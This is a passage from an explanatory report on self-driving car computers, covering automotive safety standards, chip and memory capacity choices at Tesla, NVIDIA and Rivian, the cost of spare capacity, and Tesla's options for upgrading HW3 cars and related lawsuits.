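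The standard also defines a *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time between a fault and the harm it could cause if nothing intervenes. The computer has to detect the fault and respond within that time. Engineers must estimate the maximum running time, memory and communication capacity their programs will need, and ensure that a less critical program can't block a more critical one. An overheated chip that misses its deadlines, or a recording program that takes memory the driving model needs, would fail these requirements.

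A computer can meet ISO 26262 and still have too little capacity for its driving model. If every chip works correctly but the model reacts too slowly to a cyclist, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers inadequate performance as well as foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer has to look for situations where the system performs badly and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It could use a faster chip, a smaller model or a lower maximum speed.

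UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The standard does not set a pass mark for driving performance. A manufacturer could use the calculations and tests described here as evidence that the computer is adequate, but an assessor would still have to judge whether they are convincing.

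UN Regulation 157 comes closest to setting a time limit. The car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if, when that vehicle enters the lane, the time to collision in seconds is more than:

(difference in speed ÷ 12) + 0.35

The speeds are in metres per second. The first term is the time needed for braking at 6 metres per second squared, which leaves the car about 0.35 seconds to react and apply the brakes. The other vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so the car has about 1.07 seconds in total. On Jetson Thor, the compressed version of Alpamayo 1.5 takes 0.94 seconds per decision, leaving 0.13 seconds for the cameras and brakes. If the vehicle began to move sideways just after the model had started on an image, the decision could take up to 1.88 seconds, and the car would react too late.

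The same regulation shows how long a backup may have to work. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. In most cases, it should then brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate from 130 kilometres an hour takes nine more seconds and 163 metres. After a severe failure the car may begin to stop at once, but the remaining hardware still has to steer it for those nine seconds.

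The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles and California's rules for driverless cars both require the car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. China's draft standard adds that the car must do so without depending on remote help. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving that relies on safety cases, audits and monitoring of cars on the road.

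US federal safety standards do not specify how a driving computer must perform. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. A carmaker can therefore sell a car before any regulator has checked whether its computer has enough capacity for future software.

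## Choosing or designing the chip

No standard or regulator sets a minimum computing capacity, so each carmaker has to decide how much to install. Designing and testing a chip takes several years, and the cars that use it may stay on the road for another 15. The carmaker therefore has to guess what its driving model will need long before the model exists.

### Buying a chip or designing one

Most carmakers buy a general automotive chip. NVIDIA sells Orin and its successor, Thor, and competes with America's Qualcomm, Israel's Mobileye and China's Horizon Robotics. Tesla, Rivian and the Chinese carmakers XPeng, NIO and Li Auto have designed their own chips.

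When a carmaker buys a chip, the supplier has already done much of the surrounding work. With Thor, NVIDIA supplies an operating system, software for reading the sensors and tools for running neural networks. Other carmakers use the same products and find some of the faults. But the carmaker pays the supplier's profit margin on every car and gets a chip designed for many different customers.

A carmaker that designs its own chip can choose the circuits, but it must also write the software that controls them, arrange manufacturing and show that the chip is safe. When Rivian announced its chip, RAP1, in December 2025, executives expected it to improve cost, performance and speed (Fortune, 2025). Rivian plans to put RAP1 in its R2 models from the end of 2026, according to Ye, who worked on the chip as an intern.

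### Comparing the figures

The table compares five computers. The AI4 figures come from SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that published Patel and Kostovic's study, and Orin's memory capacity comes from Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory*. Most of the other specifications come from the companies or their executives. An asterisk marks a TOPS figure that is probably not comparable with AI4's, and a dash marks a missing figure. The last column gives the minimum time per token for the earlier example model, which has ten billion four-bit parameters.

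| Computer | Date | TOPS | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Orin | 2022 | 254* | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | – | 24 ms |
| Tesla AI4, one chip | 2023 | 122 | 16 GB | 224 GB/s | up to 160 W for the whole computer | 22 ms |
| NVIDIA Thor, car version | 2025 | 1,000* | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 350 W for the developer kit | 18 ms |
| Rivian ACM3, two RAP1 chips | planned for late 2026 | 1,600* | – | – | – | – |
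| Tesla AI5, one chip | volume production planned for 2027 | about 1,000* | 96 GB | not published | – | – |

TOPS figures are hard to compare partly because the same chip can have several. NVIDIA rates the robot version of Thor at 2,070, 1,035 or 517 trillion operations a second. The highest figure is for four-bit numbers and assumes *sparsity*, meaning that engineers have set half the model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Without sparsity the speed halves, and it halves again with eight-bit numbers.

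The 1,000 TOPS that NVIDIA quotes for the car version of Thor, with eight-bit numbers, therefore probably assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, an eight-bit model would get about 500 TOPS and a 16-bit model about 250. This would explain why the studies of Thor disagreed about its 16-bit speed. The 500 trillion operations per second that Vishwanathan and colleagues list probably includes sparsity, while the 250 trillion in the lunar rover study does not. If Orin's rating of 254 TOPS also assumes sparsity, it falls to 127 without it, about the same as one AI4 chip.

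Rivian's figure has a similar problem. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, described RAP1 as a chip with 1,600 sparse TOPS, but Flaherty's *Rivian develops its own silicon for self-driving* gives 800 TOPS per chip and two chips per computer. So 1,600 could be the total for both chips, or the sparse rating of a single chip that reaches 800 without sparsity. If the second is correct, the computer would be twice as fast as under the first.

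Musk has called AI5 about 12 times as powerful as AI4, while Tesla has put its computing power at about ten times AI4's, according to *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026). At another event, Musk said AI5 would have eight times the computing power and nine times the memory of AI4, and would be 40 times better "by some metrics". The table uses the eightfold figure for computing power. Each figure could be correct for a different measure, but none shows how much faster a particular driving model would run.

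The power figures cover different parts. NVIDIA's 350 watts is for a developer kit with its own storage and power supply, while AI4's 160 watts is an upper limit for a finished car computer. NVIDIA's kit is also designed for rooms no hotter than 35 or 45°C, not for a car in summer.

Memory bandwidth is easier to compare than TOPS ratings, and it varies much less between chips. Thor's TOPS rating is eight times AI4's, but its bandwidth is only 22% higher, so Thor would generate each token just a few milliseconds sooner. Its advantage would be much larger in processing images, where processing speed matters more. No single number on a data sheet predicts how well a model will run, so a carmaker choosing between these chips should test its own model on each, with the chip hot and the car's other software running.

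### What a dedicated chip gains

A carmaker that designs its own chip can leave out circuits its software does not use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*, Musk said that removing older circuits from Tesla's AI5 made the chip small enough to fit in half a *reticle*, the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print at once.

Smaller chips are cheaper because more of them fit on each wafer, the silicon disc they are made from, and each one is less likely to contain a defect. Suppose a factory averages one defect per ten square centimetres. About 45% of chips measuring eight square centimetres would have no defect, compared with 67% of chips half that size. Since twice as many of the smaller chips fit on a wafer, the factory would get about three times as many good ones.

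The carmaker can also match the remaining circuits to its model. AI4's three neural-network processors each have a grid of 96 by 96 multipliers. In each clock cycle, a processor reads 256 bytes of image data and 128 bytes of parameters from fast memory on the chip. It can do 9,216 multiplications with them, but only by using each number many times. This suits an image network, which applies the same parameters at thousands of positions in a picture. A more general chip uses more of its area and power to fetch instructions and move data.

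Musk has claimed that AI5 will deliver three times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's products at about a tenth of the cost, according to cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026). No independent test has confirmed this, and Tesla has not started volume production. The cost comparison may also leave out the design work, which a carmaker has to recover from the cars it sells:

number of cars needed to break even = design cost ÷ saving per car

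If designing the chip and its software costs $500 million and saves $1,000 per car, the carmaker breaks even after 500,000 cars. That takes six months for a company that sells a million cars a year, but ten years for one that sells 50,000, which would have to replace the chip long before then. Rivian sells far fewer cars than Tesla, so a lower unit cost alone is unlikely to justify RAP1. The chip could still be worthwhile if it performs better or gives Rivian more control over its plans.

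### When driving models change shape

A chip closely matched to current models may be poorly suited to later ones. Tesla introduced HW3 in 2019, when most driving software used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. By 2021, Tesla was presenting software that also used transformers, the design behind language models, in which each token's meaning depends on the other tokens.

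Transformers need some calculations that are rare in convolutional networks, such as the exponentials used in attention to calculate how much each token influences the others. If the chip has no fast circuit for one of these calculations, a slower, general-purpose processor has to do it while the chip waits for the result.

A grid like AI4's is especially inefficient at generating text. The model uses each parameter only once per token, so the 128 parameters that arrive in a clock cycle allow 128 useful multiplications out of a possible 9,216, or 1.4%. The real share is lower because main memory can't deliver parameters that quickly. The grid works well when the model processes thousands of image tokens together.

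General-purpose chips handle such changes better because engineers can program them to do new kinds of calculation. But their balance of processing capacity and memory bandwidth can still be wrong for models that generate text. Between Orin and Thor, NVIDIA raised the TOPS rating almost fourfold but memory bandwidth by only a third.

A carmaker has to predict such changes many years ahead. Tesla sent the finished design of its AI5 chip to the factory in April 2026. If Tesla put the chip in a car built in 2028 and the owner kept the car for 15 years, the chip's design would be 17 years old by the end of that time.

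A carmaker with its own chip bears alone some risks that buyers of a general chip share with other companies. If the chip has a fault, as Musk says HW3 does in its memory connection, no other customers can help find it. The carmaker may also become the only reason for a factory to keep an old production line running. Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026) reports that Musk expects this to happen with AI4, which Samsung makes, and that Tesla will move its cars to AI5 once AI4 is "so old" that keeping Samsung's factories open for it is inefficient.

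### Tesla's plans after AI4

Tesla has no confirmed successor to AI4 for its cars. It announced an upgrade in April 2026, reduced the upgrade's memory in November and reportedly cancelled it in December. AI5 and AI6 are due to go in Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and in data centres.

| Chip | Memory first planned | Latest memory figure | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4 | 16 GB | 16 GB | In cars since 2023 |
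| AI4 Plus, later AI4.5 | 32 GB | 24 GB | Production planned for mid-2027, reportedly cancelled |
| AI5 | 144 GB | 96 GB | Volume production planned for 2027, first for Optimus |
| AI6 | 216 GB | 144 GB | No date for use in cars |

Musk announced the AI4 upgrade, which he called "AI4.1 or AI4 Plus", on Tesla's earnings call in April. A newer type of memory would double the capacity from 16 to 32 gigabytes per chip, and processing speed and memory bandwidth would increase by about 10%. Electrek questioned why Tesla would upgrade a computer that it considers good enough for unsupervised driving. The announcement doesn't prove that AI4 has too little capacity, because a carmaker may also have to redesign a computer when an older type of memory becomes hard to buy.

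Tesla has used the name AI4.5 for two different computers. In January 2026 it began fitting the first to some Model Ys, as described in Electrek's *Tesla quietly starts shipping Model Y with new AI4.5 computer* (2026). Tesla never formally announced this computer, which appears to have three main chips instead of two. Tesla later gave the same name to its 2027 upgrade, and reports that it cancelled AI4.5 refer to that upgrade.

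IT之家's *特斯拉AI4.5芯片有望明年推出，马斯克称内存太贵，从32GB降到24GB* (2026) reports that on 22 November Musk said Tesla had cut the upgrade's memory to 24 gigabytes because memory was so expensive, and that bandwidth would have made 32 gigabytes hard to use anyway. The bandwidth formula supports the second claim for models that read all their parameters for every decision. With 10% more bandwidth than AI4, the chip could read about 25 gigabytes in 100 milliseconds, so such a model could not use 32 gigabytes ten times a second.

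Ten days later, The Information reported that Musk had abandoned the chip, citing two people familiar with the matter. Tesla has not confirmed this. According to Faisal, the trouble began when Tesla switched to LPDDR5X, a low-power memory used in phones, and the chip could not move data fast enough.

Published specifications suggest why. AI4 uses GDDR6, memory made for graphics cards, which sends 14 gigabits a second along each of 128 data lines. The LPDDR5X in NVIDIA's Thor sends about 8.5 gigabits a second along each line, so Thor uses 256 lines to reach 273 gigabytes a second. On AI4's 128 lines, LPDDR5X would deliver only 137 gigabytes a second, 39% less than AI4 has now, and the example model would need 36 milliseconds per token instead of 22.

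To get the 10% increase Musk had promised, Tesla would have needed about 230 lines, and adding lines means redesigning part of the chip. Tesla has not published how many lines the upgrade had, so this is only a likely explanation, but it shows how a newer memory type can make a computer slower. *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설* (박, 2026) describes LPDDR5X as faster than the memory in the existing product. LPDDR5X is faster than older low-power memory, but not faster than the GDDR6 in AI4.

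Tesla is now considering whether to adapt AI5 or AI6 for cars. Besides reducing their power use, it may have to add safeguards to meet the stricter safety requirements for vehicles, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026). TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* cites an estimate that Tesla would need several hundred thousand finished AI5 boards before changing over, a volume the company does not expect to reach until mid-2027.

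Supply after that depends partly on Terafab, a chipmaking venture of Tesla and SpaceX. Terafab aimed to start volume production in the third quarter of 2028, but it is behind schedule and Musk has acknowledged that it may miss that date, according to 快科技's *特斯拉自研芯片受阻？已砍掉车载AI4.5芯片项目 或影响FSD迭代进度* (2026). Tesla is discussing backup production with Intel and has a $16.5 billion manufacturing agreement with Samsung.

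Tesla is still releasing new software for its existing computers. *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* (刘, 2026) reports that the company began rolling out version 15 of FSD in North America on 21 November. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in how the software handles safety-critical situations. This figure doesn't measure crash rates, but if even part of the improvement is real, AI4 could still run better software three years after its introduction.

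### The memory shortage

AI data centres have bought so much memory that prices have risen sharply for other buyers. In July 2026, Musk thanked the memory maker Micron for supplying Tesla at "reasonable prices" (Saleem, 2026, *Elon Musk Thanks Micron For Allocating Memory To Tesla*). By November, he was saying that an AI4 computer cost twice as much as before because of memory and storage prices (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much*).

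At the start of October, Musk announced that Tesla would cut AI5's memory from 144 to 72 gigabytes and AI6's from 216 to 144. According to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026), he said that bandwidth, which would not change, was more likely than capacity to limit performance, and that the effect on the Optimus robot should be "negligible". A day later he raised AI5's memory to 96 gigabytes. cnBeta reports that at 72 gigabytes, Tesla would have been the only company buying the smallest version of that memory.

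Tesla could plausibly cut memory capacity without losing bandwidth by using packages that hold less but have the same connections to the chip, because bandwidth depends on the number of data lines and their speed. The first AI5 sample had 12 packages. If the final version does too, each package would hold 12 gigabytes under the original plan, six after the first cut and eight now.

Whether the effect is negligible depends on AI5's memory bandwidth, which Tesla has not published. To read all 96 gigabytes of memory for each of ten decisions a second, the chip would need a bandwidth of 960 gigabytes a second. If AI5 has less than that, a model that reads all its parameters for every decision would reach the bandwidth limit before it filled the memory, and Musk would be right. If AI5 has five times AI4's 224 gigabytes a second, as Electrek expected in January, it could read 112 gigabytes per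 decision, and the memory cut would reduce the size of the largest model it could run. Bandwidth would limit a model that writes text in either case.

Memory that the chip doesn't read for every decision can also be useful. It can hold a backup model, a slow reasoning model that runs once a second, or results from earlier images. A car with less memory has to give up some of these. Musk's claim was about the robot. 李 notes in *机器人也来“抢”芯片！特斯拉下调 AI5/AI6 存储规格，为 Optimus 量产让路* that Tesla has published no test results to support it and has not quantified the effect on driving.

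李 sees the cut as evidence that robots are becoming another major source of demand for scarce memory, and that Tesla is putting them ahead of its other products. Robots are probably not yet a large part of the shortage. Tesla hopes to build more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 and eventually about 20,000. At one AI5 chip each, even 20,000 robots a week would need about 100 million gigabytes of memory a year. That is 0.2% of the 45 billion gigabytes the world produces annually, according to an estimate in a post that Musk forwarded.

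Cars need comparable amounts of memory. Adding 16 gigabytes to each of the two chips in 1.6 million cars a year, roughly Tesla's recent sales, would take 51 million gigabytes a year, enough for more than half a million robots. Tesla needs much less memory than data centres do, so it has little influence over the price. A carmaker that plans to add memory later should therefore not assume that memory will be cheaper by then.

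### How much spare capacity to install

Spare capacity, or *headroom*, is the amount by which the computer exceeds what the first driving model needs. A carmaker can estimate how long it will last with a simple formula:

years until the computer is full = log(headroom) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Usable capacity is what remains after the deductions for heat, other software and a backup. Headroom here is usable capacity divided by what the model uses at launch, so if the first model uses a quarter of the usable capacity, the headroom is four. Yearly growth is the factor by which the model's needs increase each year.

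| Growth in the model's needs | Headroom of 2 | Headroom of 4 | Headroom of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 11.4 years |
| 40% a year | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

The growth rate is the hardest part to estimate. Parameter counts grew 42,000-fold from PilotNet in 2016 to Alpamayo 1.5 in 2026, or nearly threefold a year. But PilotNet was very small and Alpamayo 1.5 is a teacher model for data centres, so models in cars have probably grown more slowly. Tesla's hardware gives lower estimates. Between HW3 and AI4, memory per chip doubled, or grew about 19% a year, and advertised bandwidth grew 35% a year.

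Better compression can offset some of the growth in a driving model's computing needs, and a developer may stop enlarging the model once it drives well enough. But if those needs grow 20% a year, a chip must start with about 15 times the capacity the model requires at launch to last 15 years, and at 40% it must start with more than 150 times. No carmaker could afford 150 times the capacity, so a private car will probably outlive the software plans made for it unless growth is slow.

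The carmaker has to repeat the calculation for memory capacity, bandwidth and processing speed, because the first one to run out stops the model from growing. For example, Tesla's cancelled upgrade would have doubled the memory but added only 10% to bandwidth and processing speed. If bandwidth is already the limit and the model's needs grow by 20% a year, the extra 10% would last about six months.

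The next step is to compare the cost of headroom now with the cost of replacing the computer later. Spare capacity is worth buying if:

cost of spare capacity < (reduction in the chance of a replacement) × (cost of a replacement in today's money)

Prices for the robot version of Thor give a rough idea of the upfront cost of spare capacity. The smaller module is $1,999 and the larger one is $2,999, or $1,000 more, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. The earlier figures for replacing HW3 were $2,900 to $3,500. At 8% interest, a $3,200 replacement five years from now is equivalent to spending about $2,180 today, so the extra $1,000 pays for itself only if the spare capacity reduces the chance of a replacement by at least 46 percentage points.

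If memory prices double the cost of the spare capacity to $2,000, the required reduction rises to 92 percentage points, and waiting is almost always cheaper. Waiting five years also lets the carmaker use a newer chip, provided the new computer fits in the car. A carmaker that plans to wait should at least provide enough cooling, electrical power and wiring for a larger computer, since these are much harder to change in a finished car.

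The calculation also leaves out safety. If a car's computer runs out of capacity after four years and the carmaker doesn't replace it until year eight, the car runs older or more heavily compressed software for four years. When deciding how long to wait, a carmaker should count the crashes that better software could have prevented in those years, although the evidence on model size and safety is too limited to estimate their number reliably.

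### Private cars and robotaxis

A larger computer is easier to justify in a robotaxi because the car drives for many more hours. Parsa and colleagues assume that private cars are on the road 5% of the time and robotaxis 65%. If a private car lasts 15 years and a robotaxi five, the private car drives for about 6,600 hours and the robotaxi for about 28,500. A $3,000 computer then costs 46 cents per hour of driving in the private car and 11 cents in the robotaxi. A robotaxi operator could spend about $13,000 on the computer before its hourly cost matched the private car's.

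The robotaxi also earns money in those hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, it would take in about $570,000 over its life, so an extra $10,000 of computing hardware would cost less than 2% of that. Few private buyers would pay an extra $10,000 for computing capacity that their car's software might need one day.

A shorter service life also makes a vehicle's future computing needs easier to predict. If those needs grow 20% a year, a robotaxi that lasts five years must start with about 2.5 times the capacity it first needs, while a private car that lasts 15 years must start with about 15 times. Tesla has released a new car computer about every four years, so a robotaxi would be roughly one generation behind when it retires, and a private car nearly four. An operator that owns its fleet can also replace the computers at its own depots, without contacting thousands of owners.

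Stricter requirements take up some of the extra capacity of a robotaxi's larger computer. Part of the computer has to stay in reserve for faults, and it runs hot for most of the day, so it needs a larger margin for heat.

Tesla chose to give its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, the same AI4 computer as its private cars rather than a larger one. Musk says AI4 is enough to drive two to three times as safely as a human. Sharing the computer lets Tesla develop one main driving model for both and buy parts in larger quantities, which helps when memory is scarce. If AI4 proves too small, Tesla could retire a Cybercab built in 2026 after about five years, but a private Model Y built that year with the same computer could still be on the road in 2041.

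## Upgrading cars that have already been sold

When a car's computer turns out to have too little capacity, the carmaker can replace it, compensate the owner or leave the car on more limited software. Tesla faces this choice with its HW3 computer, which it installed in about four million cars from 2019 to early 2023. Tesla sold those cars as ready for full self-driving but now says they can't drive unsupervised.

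### How Tesla's promise changed

In October 2016, Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving (FSD). Buyers could pay for the FSD software in advance. The computer in those cars, HW2, proved too weak, as did its successor, HW2.5.

Tesla replaced the older computers free of charge for people who had bought FSD. In a March 2019 post reproduced by Teslarati, Musk promised these buyers the new computer and added, "No change to vehicle sensors or wire harness needed," so a technician could swap the computer alone. But when Tesla introduced a monthly FSD subscription in 2021, it asked subscribers with the older computer to pay $1,500 for HW3, then cut the price to $1,000 after complaints.

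In April 2019, Musk told investors that all new Teslas now had the necessary hardware and that only the software had to improve. Tesla kept selling FSD on that basis, for up to $15,000.

Musk weakened the promise in stages after AI4 arrived in 2023. That January, he said that fitting the new computer to HW3 cars would not be economically feasible, but that HW3 would still drive more safely than a person. In October 2024, he said HW3 might fall short, and that Tesla would then upgrade FSD buyers for free. In January 2025, he conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers of people who had bought FSD, telling listeners, "That's going to be painful and difficult, but we'll get it done" (Quartz).

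Tesla then appeared to step back. In October 2025, its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that the company had "not completely given up on HW3", which suggested it still hoped to solve the problem with software.

On the April 2026 earnings call, Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD" (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He blamed its memory bandwidth, and in December he attributed the low bandwidth to a fault in the chip. IT之家 notes that Tesla had previously attributed HW3's shortcomings to self-driving needing more processing than it had expected. Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the fault.

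### What Tesla has offered since

On the April call, Musk said FSD buyers could either trade in their car at a discount for one with AI4 or have Tesla replace the computer and cameras in their current car. He said service centres would be too slow at these replacements, so Tesla would have to set up "microfactories", small production lines in big cities. He also expected it would eventually make sense to convert every HW3 car, including those whose owners never bought FSD, because the converted cars could join Tesla's robotaxi fleet.

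Musk gave no price or date for the retrofit and did not say that it would be free. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* (2026) lists who would pay and how long the work would take among the questions he left unanswered.

The plan became vaguer over the following months. On the July earnings call, Tesla gave no timetable, and Musk pointed to computers still in development instead of AI4, according to Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026). In October, shareholders holding 652,900 shares backed a question asking when owners would know whether they could upgrade for free, which ranked fifth in the shareholder vote. Tesla answered nine questions, including some that ranked lower, but nobody mentioned HW3 on the call, Lambert reported.

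At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, an owner asked whether people who had bought FSD for an HW3 car could transfer it to a new car with AI4 and get a discount. Musk said yes, but did not give a discount amount, starting date or conditions. He also did not update shareholders on the microfactories, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026).

Two days later, Tesla's website still said that FSD transfers had ended on 31 March, as Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*. Tesla has allowed transfers for limited periods before. At the company's June 2024 shareholder meeting, a shareholder asked for them to be available more regularly, and Musk replied that this was difficult because Tesla needed revenue, according to Teslarati's live blog.

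An HW3 owner therefore has a spoken promise of a discount on another car, and no confirmed way to upgrade the present one.

### What a retrofit involves

Tesla's upgrade from HW2.5 to HW3 kept the same cameras and wiring. Upgrading from HW3 to AI4 is a bigger job because Tesla changed the computer and the cameras together.

HW3 cameras record about 1.2 megapixels and AI4 cameras about 5, so a model trained on AI4 images would receive unfamiliar input from the older cameras. The cameras also differ in number and position, with three behind the windscreen in HW3 cars and two in AI4 cars.

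**Connectors and wiring.** A 1.2-megapixel camera recording 30 images a second at 12 bits per pixel produces about 0.4 gigabits of raw data a second, while a 5-megapixel camera produces about 1.8 gigabits. Every cable and connector between the camera and the computer has to carry the higher rate without errors. If an old cable can't, a technician has to remove interior panels to replace it. The AI4 computer also has a different shape and sockets, so an older car needs adapters or a version of the computer made to fit.

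**Power and cooling.** AI4 draws more power than HW3, and the car's fuses, power supply and cooling loop must all handle the increase. Some HW3 cars already overheat, so a retrofit should include a check for cooling faults. The cooling system also varies between cars. For example, Tesla added a heat pump to the Model 3 for the 2021 model year.

The software must be calibrated to the exact direction each camera points. If a front camera points one degree to the left of its calibrated direction, an object 100 metres ahead will appear 1.7 metres from its true position, about half the width of a lane. The car normally corrects small errors by comparing images as it drives, but a badly fitted camera may be too far off for it to correct.

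**Validation.** Tesla would also have to show that each converted type of car drives safely. A Model X is taller and heavier than a Model 3, its cameras sit higher, and it brakes and steers differently. Tesla built HW3 into at least six types, not counting right-hand-drive versions: the Model 3, the Model Y, and the Model S and Model X from both before and after their 2021 redesign. Tests of factory-built AI4 cars are useful evidence about converted ones, but they can't reveal faults caused by an adapter or an old cable.

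An independent conversion of a 2022 Model 3 in August 2026 suggests that the mechanical and electrical work can be done outside Tesla's factories. But this was a single car, and a fairly recent one among those with HW3, so it doesn't show whether the same method would work on a 2019 Model S. It also doesn't show how long the work would take on a production line, or whether the connections would last through years of heat and vibration. Nor does it show that the converted car drives as safely as one built with AI4, because that comparison would need far more driving than one car can do.

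### What it would cost

Tesla has not published the cost of a retrofit. Outside estimates commonly put it at $3,000 to $5,000 per car. That range is plausible, because owners out of warranty have been paying $2,900 to $3,500 for a replacement HW3 computer alone, and a retrofit would add cameras and several hours of labour. Tesla's own costs would be lower than these retail prices, but the memory shortage has raised the cost of AI4 computers since some of the estimates appeared.

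The number of eligible cars matters more than the unit price, but Tesla has not said how many HW3 owners bought FSD. In October 2026 it reported 1.74 million active FSD "subscriptions", which include people who bought the software outright (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*). That total covers every type of computer, so the number of HW3 cars with purchased FSD must be lower, probably much lower.

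The table gives the total cost for several possible numbers of cars. The $2,000 column applies if Tesla could do the work for less than outsiders expect.

| Cars converted | At $2,000 each | At $3,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $0.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 500,000 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1 million | $2 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
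| 4 million (all HW3 cars) | $8 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion |

In April, Taneja said that Tesla expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026. Converting the 500,000 cars whose buyers paid for FSD, at $3,000 to $5,000 each, would cost 6 to 10% of that. Converting all four million cars could cost most of it. Tesla could plausibly afford to keep its promise to those who paid for FSD, but it would need a separate commercial reason to convert the rest.

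Robotaxi income could be that reason. Suppose a converted car earns $20 an hour as a robotaxi and Tesla keeps a fifth. Tesla would recover the cost of a $4,000 retrofit after 1,000 hours of service, if the owner agreed to lend the car for that long and AI4 was good enough to drive it.

The work also takes space and time. To convert 500,000 cars in two years, with 250 working days a year, Tesla would have to finish 1,000 a day. If each car takes four hours and each bay is open eight hours a day, Tesla would need 500 bays, or 20 in each of 25 cities. Converting all four million cars in the same period would take 4,000 bays. This is why Musk wants production lines. Owners who live far from a big city would still have a long drive.

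Tesla could find it harder to get parts than floor space. Each AI4 computer has 32 gigabytes of memory across its two chips. Four million of them would use 128 million gigabytes, as much as Tesla needs for about two and a half years of new cars at its recent rate of sales. Tesla would be buying that memory during a shortage, and the computers it used for upgrades would not be available for new cars.

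The longer Tesla waits for a cheaper or better computer, the fewer years each car has left to use it. If a car built in 2019 lasts 15 years, a $4,000 retrofit costs about $570 per remaining year of use in 2027 and $800 in 2029. By 2029 some owners would have scrapped or sold their cars, which would lower Tesla's total bill, but those owners would receive nothing.

### Comparing the remedies

Tesla could also settle its debt to FSD buyers without touching their computers.

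| Remedy | Cost to Tesla | What the owner gets | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit | $3,000–5,000 per car, by outside estimates | The same car, with AI4 | The car can run newer software |
| Discounted trade-in | The discount, less the profit on the new car | An AI4 car, for a large further payment | The old car usually stays on the road with HW3 |
| Transfer of FSD | Lost subscription or purchase income | FSD on a new car, which the owner has to buy | Same as for a trade-in |
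| Refund | Up to $15,000 per buyer | Money back, and possibly the loss of FSD | None, unless the owner stops using FSD |
| Smaller supervised model | Development, shared by the whole fleet | Better driver assistance | Probably better than the older software, but the driver must watch |

A refund would probably cost Tesla more than a retrofit. Some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000, according to 快科技. Refunding 500,000 people at those prices would cost $4 billion to $7.5 billion, compared with $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for retrofits. A court might award less than the full price, because buyers have had supervised driving features for years. A refund would spare owners from having to trust another forecast about what a computer will be able to do.

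A trade-in discount may cost Tesla nothing. Taneja put the gross margin on its cars, excluding regulatory credits, at 19.2% in the first quarter of 2026. At that margin, Tesla earns about $7,700 in gross profit on a $40,000 car, so it would still earn about $2,700 after a $5,000 discount. Tesla gains that amount when the discount keeps a customer from switching to another brand, but it loses $5,000 when the customer would have bought another Tesla anyway.

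The same offer can be poor value for the owner. If FSD otherwise costs $100 a month, transferring it saves $6,000 over five years, but the owner has to buy a new car years earlier than planned. Someone who paid for FSD in 2019 and can't afford another Tesla gets no benefit. Even in the new car, version 15 of FSD still requires a supervising driver.

Trade-ins also do little to reduce the number of HW3 cars, because Tesla or a dealer normally resells the old car with the same computer and cameras. If the next owner subscribes to FSD, the road is no safer than before. Of the remedies in the table, only a retrofit gives the existing car a better computer.

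The smaller model, FSD v14 Lite, is the cheapest remedy per car and the only one that has reached owners in large numbers. It also helps owners who never bought FSD, because they can subscribe. But it does not give FSD buyers what they paid for, because Tesla sold FSD as software that would eventually drive without supervision, and v14 Lite can't.

Fairness also depends on which owners a remedy covers. People who bought FSD outright have the strongest claim. Subscribers have a weaker claim because they paid monthly for a supervised feature and received it. Owners who neither bought nor subscribed to FSD may have paid more for the car because Tesla said it was ready for self-driving, but that loss is harder to measure. People who bought FSD and then sold the car are the hardest cases, because they may have recovered part of the price from the next owner, who now has the software and would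 presumably get any retrofit.

A fair scheme would let FSD buyers choose between a free retrofit and a refund, with a trade-in as an extra option. Tesla's December offer includes only the trade-in, which requires buying another car.

### Lawsuits over the hardware claims

The main American case began before Musk admitted that HW3 could not drive unsupervised. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed California drivers who had bought FSD to sue Tesla as a class. The class includes only buyers who are not bound by Tesla's arbitration clause. Most Tesla customers accepted that clause, which requires them to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. Lin did not decide whether Tesla had misled the drivers.

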